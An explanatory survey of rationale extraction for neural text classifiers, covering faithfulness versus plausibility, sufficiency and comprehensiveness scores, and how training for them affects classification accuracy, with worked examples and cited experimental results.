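# Faithfulness criteria and classifier accuracy in rationale extraction

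## What a rationale is and when explaining a classifier can change its accuracy

Text classification assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a sentiment classifier decides whether a review is favorable. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose inner workings do not show which words mattered to a decision. Researchers have therefore developed methods that pick out those words and present them as the reason for the decision, called a rationale. Some methods leave the classifier unchanged. Others change how it learns or what it reads, which may make it less accurate. How much accuracy it loses depends partly on what the researchers require of a good explanation.

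### From a review to a probability

To classify the film review "A wonderful film, superbly acted", a classifier first splits it into tokens, the units it processes, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This review has six, counting the comma. The classifier then uses the tokens to compute a probability for each category and chooses the category with the highest probability. If it gives 0.98 to "positive" and 0.02 to "negative", its answer is "positive", with a predicted probability of 0.98.

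A classifier learns from texts that people have labeled. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns tokens into probabilities, to reduce a loss, which measures its error on those texts. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). For the review, the loss is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, if the correct label is "positive", and −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, if it is "negative".

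Accuracy is a cruder measure because it is only the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly, however narrowly. If the probability of "positive" for a positive text fell from 0.98 to 0.60, cross-entropy on that text would rise from 0.02 to 0.51, but accuracy would stay the same because "positive" would still be the most probable label. A change in training can therefore alter many probabilities without making any correct answer wrong.

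A reader can see why a simple classifier gives a particular answer. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with six hand-made features. Each word from a list of positive words adds 2.5 to a review's score, each word from a list of negative words subtracts 5.0, and the other four features make smaller adjustments. The classifier gives their sample review a 0.70 probability of being positive, and a reader can work out by hand how much each feature contributed. A neural network learns its own features and spreads them over a very large number of weights, so a reader can't trace its answers in the same way.

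### Rationales, extractors and complements

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, defined a rationale as a subset of the input words that forms short, coherent pieces of text and is enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full input. In one of their examples, a beer review comes with a five-star rating for the beer's look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Without the brevity requirement, the whole review would qualify as a rationale because it always reproduces its own prediction, but it would explain nothing. Other researchers use the word more loosely, for any subset of tokens offered as the explanation, whether or not it meets these conditions. The looser sense is more useful when the quality of the rationale is in question.

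The extractor is the part of the system that chooses the tokens. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes a general form in which the extractor gives every token an importance score and keeps the top k percent. An extractor for the film review might score "wonderful" and "superbly" highest. If it keeps the top third, those two tokens are the rationale, and the remaining tokens, "A film, acted", are the complement.

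Some extractors are fixed formulas. One kind computes the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to each token, which measures how sensitive the probability is to small changes in that token. Another perturbs the input, for instance by removing one token at a time and recording how much the probability changes. An extractor can also be a neural network trained on data. Terminology varies between papers. Lei and colleagues call the classifier the "encoder", but some later work uses that word for the extractor.

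### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

This classifier may not have relied on "wonderful" and "superbly" to call a review positive, even though they look like good reasons. It might have learned that reviews containing the word "film" tend to be kinder than those containing "movie". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real basis. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

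Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Testing whether explanations help users make better decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

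Experiments have found that faithfulness and agreement with human reasons do not always occur together. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and extracted rationales with two methods. The rationales scored well on faithfulness tests but differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts gave. The expert comparison covered only ten cases, so it gives little idea of how common the mismatch is. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested the faithfulness of rationales that people had marked in six datasets and found that they did not necessarily score well.

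Since nobody can observe a network's reasons directly, such tests examine its behavior instead. Three criteria are common:

- Sufficiency asks whether the classifier keeps its prediction when it reads the rationale alone.
- Comprehensiveness asks whether the classifier loses confidence in its prediction when the rationale is missing.
- Simulatability asks whether explanations help an observer, either a person or a second model, to predict what the classifier will answer.

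An explanation that does well on one of these questions may do poorly on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders.

### Three ways to combine a classifier with an explanation

A classifier's answer depends on its weights and its input, so an explanation can affect accuracy only by changing one of them. Whether it does depends on how the researchers designed the system.

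In post hoc explanation, the classifier is fully trained before the extractor is applied. Given the review "A wonderful film, superbly acted", the classifier predicts "positive" with probability 0.98, and the extractor then scores the six tokens. As Chan and colleagues point out, this cannot affect task performance. Gradient formulas compute derivatives, as training does, but they don't update the weights. Perturbation formulas run the classifier on altered versions of the review, but they use those outputs only to compute the scores, and the classifier's prediction is still the one it made for the intact text. A bad extractor therefore gives a misleading account of the classifier without changing its accuracy.

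Even post hoc scores could lower accuracy indirectly, if people use them to choose between classifiers. Carton and colleagues tested the human-marked rationales on several types of model. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a pretrained neural network and the most accurate model they tried, than for logistic regression or random forests, two older and simpler methods. A team that picked its classifier by this score could end up with a less accurate one, even though the scoring wouldn't change any individual classifier.

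**Joint training with explanation losses.** Here the researchers add terms to the loss that reward good explanations, and train the classifier on the sum. Chan and colleagues write it as

L = L_task + α_f · L_faith + α_p · L_plaus

where L_task is cross-entropy, L_faith penalizes unfaithful rationales, L_plaus penalizes rationales that differ from those people marked, and the two α's set how much each penalty counts. The finished classifier still reads the whole review. But its weights are no longer the ones that cross-entropy alone would have produced. If cross-entropy calls for raising a particular weight and the faithfulness term calls for lowering it, training settles on a compromise, and the compromise can cost correct answers. If both call for the same change, the extra term need not cost anything.

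In Chan and colleagues' system, this pressure falls mostly on the classifier. The system keeps only the top k percent of tokens, and gradients do not pass through this all-or-nothing cut, so by default the faithfulness term cannot correct the extractor. Instead, it changes the classifier until its behavior fits the rationale. In one variant, the extractor and classifier share part of their network, and the shared part responds to every term. A better faithfulness score after joint training may therefore mean that the classifier has changed to match its explanation, not that the explanation describes the original classifier more accurately.

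In **select-then-predict models**, such as Lei and colleagues' system, an extractor first selects tokens and the classifier receives only those, which in the running example are "wonderful" and "superbly". The classifier's weights will also differ because it trains on such fragments, but the distinctive change is to its input. If the extractor leaves out a word that would have reversed the classification, no setting of the classifier's weights can recover it. The advantage is that we know for certain which tokens the classifier received. Jacovi and Goldberg would still test the explanation, because in their view a model designed to be interpretable must be shown to be so, like any other model.

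### Measuring accuracy and explanations together

Early work on rationales used different datasets and scores, which made methods hard to compare. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled a common benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, with tasks ranging from film reviews to fact checking and the results of clinical trials. It proposed reporting how well each system performs the task, how closely its rationales agree with the human ones, and, where the extractor gives graded importance scores, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of its rationales. Agreement with people measures plausibility. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are deletion scores, which measure how far the predicted probability drops after part of the text is deleted, and they need no human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were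 the best, and they left how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

Deletion scores depend on how many tokens count as the rationale, and an extractor that ranks every token doesn't set that number. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to use the average length of the human rationales for the dataset. The other, which Chan and colleagues also adopted, is to take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens as the rationale in turn, compute the drop in probability each time, and average the results. For a film review of 774 tokens, the average length in the benchmark, these rationales contain roughly 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens.

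Suppose that deleting each of these five rationales from a long review lowers the predicted probability by 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. The comprehensiveness score is the average, 0.26. (The formula in *ERASER* starts its sum at a zeroth step. If nothing has been deleted at that step, the divisor is six and the score is 0.22, but the ranking of extractors stays the same.) Because the rationales are nested, the top 1% of tokens is missing in all five tests, while a token ranked 40% of the way down is missing only in the last. An extractor therefore scores higher if it puts the most influential tokens first. The score works less well on short texts. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in the same benchmark, the average input has 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% of it are both less than one token.

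The benchmark's results for film reviews are an example of post hoc explanation. DeYoung and colleagues trained one neural classifier and applied four extractors to it. The first used attention, the weights the network uses to combine its tokens. The second used gradients, and the third used LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The fourth assigned scores at random. They report task performance as F1, a score that falls with both false alarms and misses.

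| Extractor | Task performance (F1) | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.970 | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.970 | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.970 | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.970 | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Every row uses the same classifier, so task performance is identical, but the explanations differ a good deal. Attention agrees best with the human rationales, while LIME has the best deletion scores but agrees with them hardly more than random scoring does.

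Searching for better explanations of a fixed classifier cannot reduce its accuracy, but the classifier's behavior limits how good the explanations can be. Training the classifier to improve its explanation scores removes that limit but can reduce accuracy. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, trained language models for sufficiency, comprehensiveness, simulatability and consistency. Consistency requires similar explanations for inputs that the classifier represents similarly. Accuracy fell far more under some criteria than others, and they suggest that this depends on how well each criterion's goal aligns with cross-entropy. Which criteria can researchers train for without losing accuracy, and does alignment with cross-entropy explain the difference?

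## Sufficiency: predicting from the rationale alone

Sufficiency is the easiest of these criteria to relate to cross-entropy, because both depend on the probability that the classifier gives to a label. DeYoung and colleagues define it as the drop in the predicted class's probability when the classifier reads only the rationale:

SUFF = p(x) − p(r)

Here x is the full input and r is the rationale. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, p refers in both terms to the class that the classifier predicted from x, even if it would predict another class from r.

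For "A wonderful film, superbly acted", the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.98. If it gives 0.95 when given only the rationale "wonderful", SUFF is 0.03, which is good because lower is better. If the rationale were "film" and the probability fell to 0.55, SUFF would be 0.43. The score can also be negative. If "wonderful" alone produced 0.99, SUFF would be −0.01, meaning that the rest of the review made the classifier slightly less confident.

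Some papers reverse the scale. Carton and colleagues use 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r)), which counts negative differences as zero and makes higher scores better. On their scale, the rationale "wonderful" scores 0.97.

### What sufficiency implies about accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels every text in a test set twice, once from the full input and once from the rationale. If it gives a text the same label both times, it is either right both times or wrong both times. Only texts whose label changes can make the two accuracies differ, so

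|accuracy on full inputs − accuracy on rationales| ≤ share of inputs whose predicted label changes

If a classifier gets 90% of 1,000 reviews right and changes its label on 50 of them when given only the rationales, its accuracy must then lie between 85% and 95%. The change in accuracy is often smaller than five percentage points because label changes in opposite directions cancel. If 30 of the 50 go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one percentage point.

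The average sufficiency score does not measure how many labels change. With two classes, the label changes only when the probability of the predicted class falls below 0.5. If that probability starts at 0.98 for a review, it has to fall by more than 0.48, but if it starts at 0.52, a fall of 0.03 is enough. Carton and colleagues found that the score was a poor guide to accuracy when RoBERTa read only the rationales that people had marked. On e-SNLI, the rationales scored 0.77 on the reversed scale, and accuracy fell. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, they scored 0.85, and accuracy rose. On SST, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews, they scored almost the same as on MultiRC, but accuracy fell.

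The inequality also doesn't measure whether the classifier is accurate. Take the negative review "A wonderful film, if you need help falling asleep". A classifier that fails to detect the sarcasm might give "positive" a probability of 0.98, and give it 0.98 again when the input is only "wonderful". The rationale is then perfectly sufficient even though the prediction is wrong. A faithful explanation of a mistake should identify whatever caused it, so this isn't a flaw in the score.

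Chan and colleagues found good sufficiency alongside very poor classification. They trained a classifier and an extractor on SST, then applied both to other tasks without further training. On SST, one version of their system had a SUFF of 0.113 and an accuracy of 93.7%. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, its SUFF was better, at 0.062, but its F1 for detecting hate speech was 4.5 out of 100.

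### The training loss and what it rewards

To train for sufficiency, Chan and colleagues compare two cross-entropies. CE(x) is the loss when the classifier reads the full text and CE(r) is the loss when it reads the rationale. They compute both for the correct label, because the predicted label can change from one training step to the next. The sufficiency loss is

L_suff = max(−m, CE(r) − CE(x)) + m

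where m is a margin that the researchers choose. If "positive" is the correct label for the running example, CE(x) is 0.020 and CE(r) is 0.051. With a margin of 0.1, the sufficiency loss is 0.131. It reaches zero once CE(r) is lower than CE(x) by at least 0.1, and after that it has no further effect on the weights. Without the margin, the loss would have no lower limit, because CE(x) can grow indefinitely as the classifier gets worse at reading full texts.

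Now add this to the task loss with weight a. Until the margin is reached, and leaving out a constant that does not affect training, the sum is

CE(x) + a · [CE(r) − CE(x)] = (1 − a) · CE(x) + a · CE(r)

With a = 0.5, the full text and the rationale count equally. The second term is what an ordinary training example with the text "wonderful" and the label "positive" would contribute. Training for sufficiency therefore resembles adding shortened copies of the reviews to the training set, each with its correct label. Both terms fall when the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability, which is why sufficiency seems to align with cross-entropy. Unlike an ordinary dataset, this one has several shortened copies of each review, because Chan and colleagues average the loss over rationales of several lengths, and the copies change if the extractor changes its selection during training.

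A shortened copy may not be useful even if its label is correct. Suppose the extractor reduces the negative review "Not a wonderful film" to "wonderful". CE(r) falls on this copy if the classifier treats "wonderful" as a sign of a negative review, but the running example requires the opposite. No classifier can fit both copies, so the best it can do with the word alone is to give each label a probability equal to the share of "wonderful" copies with that label. The same weights also process the full reviews, so this compromise could affect those predictions too.

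The weight a matters as well. At a = 1, CE(x) disappears from the sum and the classifier trains only on the rationale until the margin is reached. After that, it trains only on the full text. The two stages combine into one expression:

total loss at a = 1: max(CE(x), CE(r) + m)

If CE(x) is already below m, training never reaches the second stage, because CE(r) cannot be negative. In the running example, CE(x) is 0.020 and m is 0.1, so the full text would have no direct influence on the classifier's weights, and the classifier would have to read full reviews with what it had learned from fragments. When a is above 1, the coefficient of CE(x) becomes negative, so worse predictions from full texts lower the loss until the margin is reached. Chan and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for a, and 0.5 usually gave the best balance of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance.

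### A classifier that ignores its input

A classifier can have perfect sufficiency even if its accuracy is no better than chance. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 whatever it reads, p(x) and p(r) are always equal, so SUFF is zero for every rationale of every review. If half the reviews are negative, its accuracy is 50%.

The combined loss does penalize this classifier. Its cross-entropy is 0.020 on positive reviews and 3.912 on negative ones, an average of 1.966 if there are equally many of each. The average is the same for rationales and full texts, so the combined loss is 1.966 for any a. A useful classifier that gave the correct label a probability of 0.98 from every full text and 0.95 from every rationale would have a combined loss of 0.036 at a = 0.5. But the constant classifier does better on the difference CE(r) − CE(x) alone, scoring 0 against the useful classifier's 0.031.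 The combined loss penalizes it only because both terms measure error against the correct label.

Other sufficiency losses do not use the correct label. Chan and colleagues also tried one of these, the KL divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities computed from the rationale are from those computed from the full text. It is zero for the constant classifier. Adding the task loss would still penalize that classifier, but the KL term rewards agreement on wrong answers as much as on right ones. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.98 from the full text of a negative review and 0.60 from its rationale. The KL term would fall if the rationale's prediction moved closer to the mistaken 0.98. In the correct-label version, CE(r) is 0.92 and CE(x) is 3.91, so the margin is already reached and only the task loss has an effect, pushing the full-text prediction toward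 "negative".

The alignment with cross-entropy therefore comes from this particular loss and its use of the correct label, and the sufficiency score itself lacks it. The choice of loss may matter less in practice than the algebra implies. On SST, Chan and colleagues' classifier reached 93.1% accuracy with the KL version and 93.7% with the margin version, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

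Real classifiers can behave almost like the constant one on some inputs. Carton and colleagues used a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which people had highlighted personal attacks. A harmless comment has nothing to highlight, so its rationale is empty. Their classifier predicted "no attack" even when given no text, and the empty rationale for the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." scored 0.971 on the reversed scale.

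To correct for such defaults, they compare each rationale with an empty input:

normalized sufficiency = (Suff(r) − Suff(empty)) / (1 − Suff(empty))

In the running example, "wonderful" scores 0.97 before normalization. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 on an empty input, the empty input scores 0.52 and the normalized score for "wonderful" is 0.94. If that probability is 0.94 instead, the normalized score is only 0.25, because the word adds little to a prediction the classifier would have made anyway. For the constant classifier, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so it no longer yields a perfect score. With this correction, the rationales for harmless comments scored barely better than empty inputs. Namazov and colleagues used the same normalization for court cases and also reported F1 on the rationales alone, which, unlike the normalized score, depends on the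 correct labels.

### Classifying from the words people marked

If training on shortened texts with correct labels helps classification, human rationales should work well, because people select them to justify the correct label. Carton and colleagues compared three arrangements using RoBERTa on six datasets: training and testing on full texts, training on full texts and testing on rationales, and training and testing on rationales. They expected the first to be the most accurate, since full texts contain all the information and match the training data. But on four of the six datasets, one of the two arrangements tested on rationales was more accurate.

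Training on rationales made the classifier better at predicting labels from rationales alone in four datasets, most clearly in e-SNLI. Part of that gain may come from label leakage, where the selection of words reveals the label regardless of what the words mean. Annotators of e-SNLI followed different instructions for different labels. They marked close to 40% of the tokens when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16% when it neither followed from the other nor contradicted it. A classifier trained on these rationales could learn to predict the label from their length.

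In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained BERT, another pretrained network, on both full texts and human rationales. Its accuracy on e-SNLI rationales was close to 100%, which they attribute to leakage. A BERT trained only on full texts may instead make errors on rationales that contain enough information, because shortened texts are unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that the true value of the rationales lies between the two models' results.

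On MultiRC the rationales helped even without such training. BERT answered 68% of the questions correctly from the full text and 74% from the rationales. Roughly one answer in five changed, many more than the gain in accuracy suggests. BERT got 26% of the questions wrong from the rationales but answered 27% of those correctly from the full text, so using the rationales made about 7% of all answers wrong. It must also have corrected about 13% to produce the six-point gain.

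On MultiRC, Carton, Kanoria and Tan also removed rationale tokens at random, and accuracy stayed above the full-text level until about 40% were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. An extractor that has to keep its rationales very short therefore risks the more harmful error, leaving out relevant tokens. On the other two datasets they studied, the full text became the better input before 10% of the rationale tokens had been removed.

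### Does a good score predict better learning?

These experiments gave the classifier human rationales at test time, when a working system would have none. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) used them only in training. They added a loss that pushed the classifier's attention toward the tokens people had marked, then tested the classifier on full texts. They trained four pretrained models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) three times on each of 14 tasks from six datasets. If sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is, accuracy should have improved most on the datasets with the most sufficient rationales.

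Average F1 rose in six of the 14 tasks for BERT and GPT-Neo, seven for Pythia and eight for ModernBERT. The improvements were consistent across training runs in five of BERT's six tasks but in none of GPT-Neo's. BERT's largest gain, about 14%, came in recognizing arguments on topics absent from its training data. Sufficiency did not reliably predict where gains would occur. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency score and improvement was −0.49, which is the expected direction because lower scores are better, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. With only six datasets, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

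The result was clearer for individual texts. Surprisingly, classifiers tended to be right more often on texts whose rationales had poor sufficiency. For each model, Kamp and colleagues took the task where it had gained most and compared the tenth of texts with the highest (worst) sufficiency scores to the tenth with the lowest. After attention training, the share of correct predictions was higher in the high-scoring group by 62 percentage points for BERT, 75 for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and only 1 for ModernBERT.

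Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues describe the score using the correct label's probability, whereas the usual definition uses the predicted label's. With two classes, the correct label's probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, meaning the original prediction was right, and can rise by more than 0.5 only if the original prediction was wrong. BERT's results on the argument task show exactly these cutoffs.

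Their broader interpretation, which does not depend on the cutoffs, is that the score measures how much the words outside the rationale change the prediction, so they propose calling it "contextual impact". If a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.55 from the full text and 0.54 from the rationale, SUFF is 0.01, although the classifier is barely confident in the label from the rationale alone. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.80, SUFF is 0.18, although the rationale alone is enough for a confident prediction. For the same human rationales, average scores were mostly positive with BERT and mostly negative with ModernBERT, so a rationale's sufficiency is always relative to a particular classifier.

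Directing BERT's attention to the marked words did not bring its sufficiency scores closer to zero. The results therefore cast doubt on using the score to choose good training material, but they don't show what happens when a model is trained directly for sufficiency.

### Adding rationales to the training set

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, used a training loss closer to the mixture of CE(x) and CE(r). Their classifiers read cancer pathology reports and predicted which of 69 body sites the cancer had started in. Specialists had highlighted the words that supported the diagnosis, and Metzner and colleagues added each highlight to the training set as a separate example with the correct label. With 87,252 reports and 96,679 rationales, the mixture has *a* ≈ 0.53 if each example counts equally.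 For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the same reports plus 96,679 further reports.

Two classifiers were tested on 22,012 full reports. Both used Clinical Longformer, a network pretrained on medical text, and one had an additional attention mechanism for phrases.

| Training data | Accuracy, basic classifier | Accuracy, classifier with phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.885 | 0.900 |
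| Reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| Reports and further reports | 0.903 | 0.908 |
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.780 |
| Complements only | 0.881 | 0.900 |

Adding rationales did not reduce accuracy, as one would expect if the two terms are compatible. The gains of 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points were not statistically significant, although the phrase-attention classifier's F1, averaged equally over the 69 sites, rose significantly from 0.597 to 0.617. Adding more reports improved both measures more. The comparison favors the additional reports in one respect, because they came from new cases, while most of the information in the rationales was already in the training reports. It is still the relevant comparison for deciding what to pay annotators for, and Metzner and colleagues recommend labeling more reports if accuracy is the goal.

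Training on rationales alone corresponds to a = 1 before the margin is reached. It lowered the basic classifier's score by 8.4 points and the other classifier's by 12. The average rationale had about 14 words and the average report almost 600. These classifiers were trained on fragments covering about 4% of the text and then tested on whole reports. A classifier trained on complements, which lacked the highlighted words, scored only slightly lower than before, so the reports evidently contained other clues to the diagnosis.

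Adding smaller numbers of rationales had erratic effects. Without added rationales, the basic classifier's F1 for kidney cancer was 0.521. When Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites, it was 0.522, 0.554 and 0.432, respectively. The rationales may also be unrepresentative, because specialists wrote them when they disagreed with a diagnosis suggested by an earlier automatic system.

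Metzner and colleagues also used sufficiency to decide which rationales to keep. On the reversed scale, a threshold of 0.2 removed about 2,500 of the 96,679 rationales, and a threshold of 0.817 removed about 15,700. Neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points from using all of them. For the basic classifier, average F1 over the cancer sites rose from 0.571 to 0.586 with the lower threshold and to 0.580 with the higher one. For the phrase-attention classifier, it rose from 0.617 to 0.620 with the lower threshold but fell to 0.610 with the higher one.

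## Comprehensiveness: losing the prediction when the rationale is removed

Sufficiency depends on what the classifier does with the rationale alone, and comprehensiveness on what it does with everything else. DeYoung and colleagues delete the rationale from the text and measure how far the probability of the predicted class drops:

COMP = p(x) − p(c)

Here c is the complement, and p is again the probability of the class that the classifier predicted from the full input x. If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.30 without the rationale, COMP is 0.68. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means the deleted words counted against the prediction. The formula is the sufficiency formula with the complement in place of the rationale, so a rationale is comprehensive when the words outside it are insufficient.

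People who justify a decision don't usually try to give all the evidence for it. Someone who has to explain why a review is favorable can stop after one good reason. DeYoung and colleagues hired annotators to mark all the evidence in part of their benchmark's film review dataset, because the original annotators had not necessarily done so.

### When another word can take over

Suppose the rationale for "A wonderful film, superbly acted" is "wonderful". Deleting that word leaves "A film, superbly acted", and the classifier still gives "positive" a probability of 0.96. COMP is only 0.02, although the classifier did use "wonderful". With both "wonderful" and "superbly" deleted, the probability is 0.55, and restoring "wonderful" alone raises it to 0.95. Either word is nearly enough for the prediction, so deleting just one barely lowers the probability.

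A low score is therefore ambiguous, because the rationale may have had no influence, or the remaining words may have been enough to produce the same prediction. "Film" could also have a COMP of 0.02 in this review. Sufficiency distinguishes the two cases, since SUFF is 0.03 for "wonderful" and 0.43 for "film".

Lengthening the rationale can raise the score. With "superbly" added, the complement is "A film, acted" and COMP rises to 0.43. But the rationale is then less concise, and at the extreme it is the whole review. Xie and colleagues suggest that explanations covering more words are typically more comprehensive. They trained two versions of an attention-based extractor, one that gives every token some weight and one that sets many weights to exactly zero. The first had the higher COMP on all three of their datasets, for instance 0.323 against 0.273 on film reviews, but the gaps were within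 the uncertainty over five runs. Length may not be the direct cause either, since the test deletes the same share of tokens for both versions. Tokens with zero weight are tied, so a rationale that must contain half the text may include some of them arbitrarily.

The other way is to change the classifier. Training could make it give "A film, superbly acted" a probability of 0.55, as if "superbly" were not there. COMP for "wonderful" would then be 0.43 with no change to the rationale. But a new review whose only favorable word is "superbly" might also get 0.55 and only just count as positive. Suppose the new review is "A slow film, superbly acted", and "slow" lowers the log-odds of "positive" (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "negative") by 0.5. The original classifier would give this review 0.94, but the retrained one would give it 0.43 and classify it as negative.

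### A loss that rewards mistakes on the complement

Chan and colleagues train for comprehensiveness with a mirror image of their sufficiency loss:

L_comp = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(c)) + m

Both cross-entropies use the correct label. Xie and colleagues' version has the same form but uses the predicted label. In the running example, CE(x) is 0.020 and CE(c) is 0.041, so with a margin of 0.1 the loss is 0.079. The loss reaches zero once CE(c) exceeds CE(x) by the margin, when the probability of the correct label given the complement falls to about 0.89. The margin again keeps the loss from falling without limit.

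Adding the task loss, with weight a on the comprehensiveness loss and without the constant, gives

CE(x) + a · [CE(x) − CE(c)] = (1 + a) · CE(x) − a · CE(c)

The first term only gives full texts more weight. The minus sign in the second term causes the trouble. In the sufficiency loss, a shortened text works like an extra training example with the correct label. Here it has the opposite effect, because the total loss falls when the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. An ordinary training set might contain the short review "A film, superbly acted" with the label "positive". At a = 0.5, this review has a weight of 1.5 and each complement has a weight of −0.5. If three longer reviews left this same text as their complement, those complements would exactly cancel the short review's contribution, as long as none of the four had reached the margin.

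If the complement contains no evidence, the reversed example can be harmless. When the rationale contains both cues, the positive review "A wonderful film, superbly acted" and the negative review "A dreadful film, clumsily acted" both leave "A film, acted". If the labels are equally common, the best prediction for that text is 0.5, where the cross-entropy is 0.69 for either label. With a CE(x) of 0.02 for each full review, this prediction already satisfies any margin up to 0.67, so the loss has no further effect. A larger margin distorts the prediction because the loss is lower when the classifier treats neutral text as evidence for one label. At a margin of 1, the two reviews' comprehensiveness losses add up to 0.65 if the classifier gives each label 0.5, but to 0.57 if it gives one label 0.64 and the other 0.36.

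### Three premises behind the conflict

The argument that this training lowers accuracy holds only if the complement still contains evidence, the classifier uses the same weights for complements and intact texts, and the rationale cannot expand to include the remaining evidence.

If a review has only one cue and the rationale contains it, the first premise fails. The classifier should be unsure about what is left, and the two losses agree. How often this happens depends on the texts. Metzner and colleagues' cancer reports were at the other extreme, since a classifier trained only on the text outside the rationales was almost as accurate as one trained on full reports.

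The second premise would fail if a classifier learned to recognize texts with missing words and lost confidence only on those texts. Its accuracy on intact reviews could stay the same, but the drop in probability would be a response to the deletion itself rather than to the loss of those particular words. However, some complements don't show that words are missing. "A film, superbly acted" is an ordinary phrase, so the classifier cannot treat it differently from a new review with the same wording. Having a separate network read the complements is a more reliable way to avoid the premise.

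The third premise fails when the rationale is long enough to include every cue. Chan and colleagues average their loss over several rationale lengths, so the premise can hold at some lengths and fail at others. In the six-token review, a rationale with 50% of the tokens can include both "wonderful" and "superbly", but one with 20% can include only one of them.

Even when all three premises hold, lower confidence need not produce wrong answers, since a fall from 0.96 to 0.89 leaves the label unchanged. But Xie and colleagues found that training for comprehensiveness reduced accuracy more than training for sufficiency did. Their explanation is that both kinds of training pick out important words, but comprehensiveness puts less emphasis on picking few of them. The minus sign is a more direct explanation, though their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

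### How far a classifier adapts to its rationales

Chan and colleagues used a fixed rule as the extractor, so only the classifier could change. They trained classifiers on SST, a dataset of short film-review excerpts, with four kinds of rationale. COMP was 0.171 with random importance scores, 0.232 with the words people had marked, and 0.242 with the inverse of those human rationales, which ranks the unmarked words first. It was highest, at 0.292, with integrated gradients, which computes importance from the classifier's own gradients.

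A classifier can learn to depend on the words people considered irrelevant about as much as on the ones they chose. An ordinary classifier with integrated-gradient rationales had a comprehensiveness of only 0.119, lower than that of the classifier trained with random rationales. The random rationales are unlikely to have identified the words that mattered. Training with them probably made the classifier more sensitive to deletions in general. Its SUFF of 0.327, compared with 0.258 for the ordinary classifier, supports this explanation.

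A second experiment used a trained extractor that shared part of its network with the classifier, and varied the losses:

| Faithfulness losses in training | COMP (higher is better) | SUFF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.350 | 0.310 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.166 | 0.152 |
| Both | 0.302 | 0.113 |

The comparison with the system in the first row is only approximate because that system had separate networks. Comprehensiveness training alone gave the best COMP and the worst SUFF. One classifier that would fit this pattern has high confidence only when its input contains all the evidence. Its confidence drops both when the rationale is removed and when the rationale is the only input. Adding the sufficiency loss rules this out, because the classifier must then also predict from the rationale alone. Chan and colleagues conclude that the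 two losses complement each other.

### An adversary that reads the complement

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, put the penalty on the extractor instead. They started from select-then-predict models like Lei and colleagues', which train the extractor and the classifier together without checking the unselected words. In such a model, an extractor that has learned to tell negative reviews from positive ones could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The classifier would learn to infer the label from the word's position and could always be right, although the selected words explain nothing.

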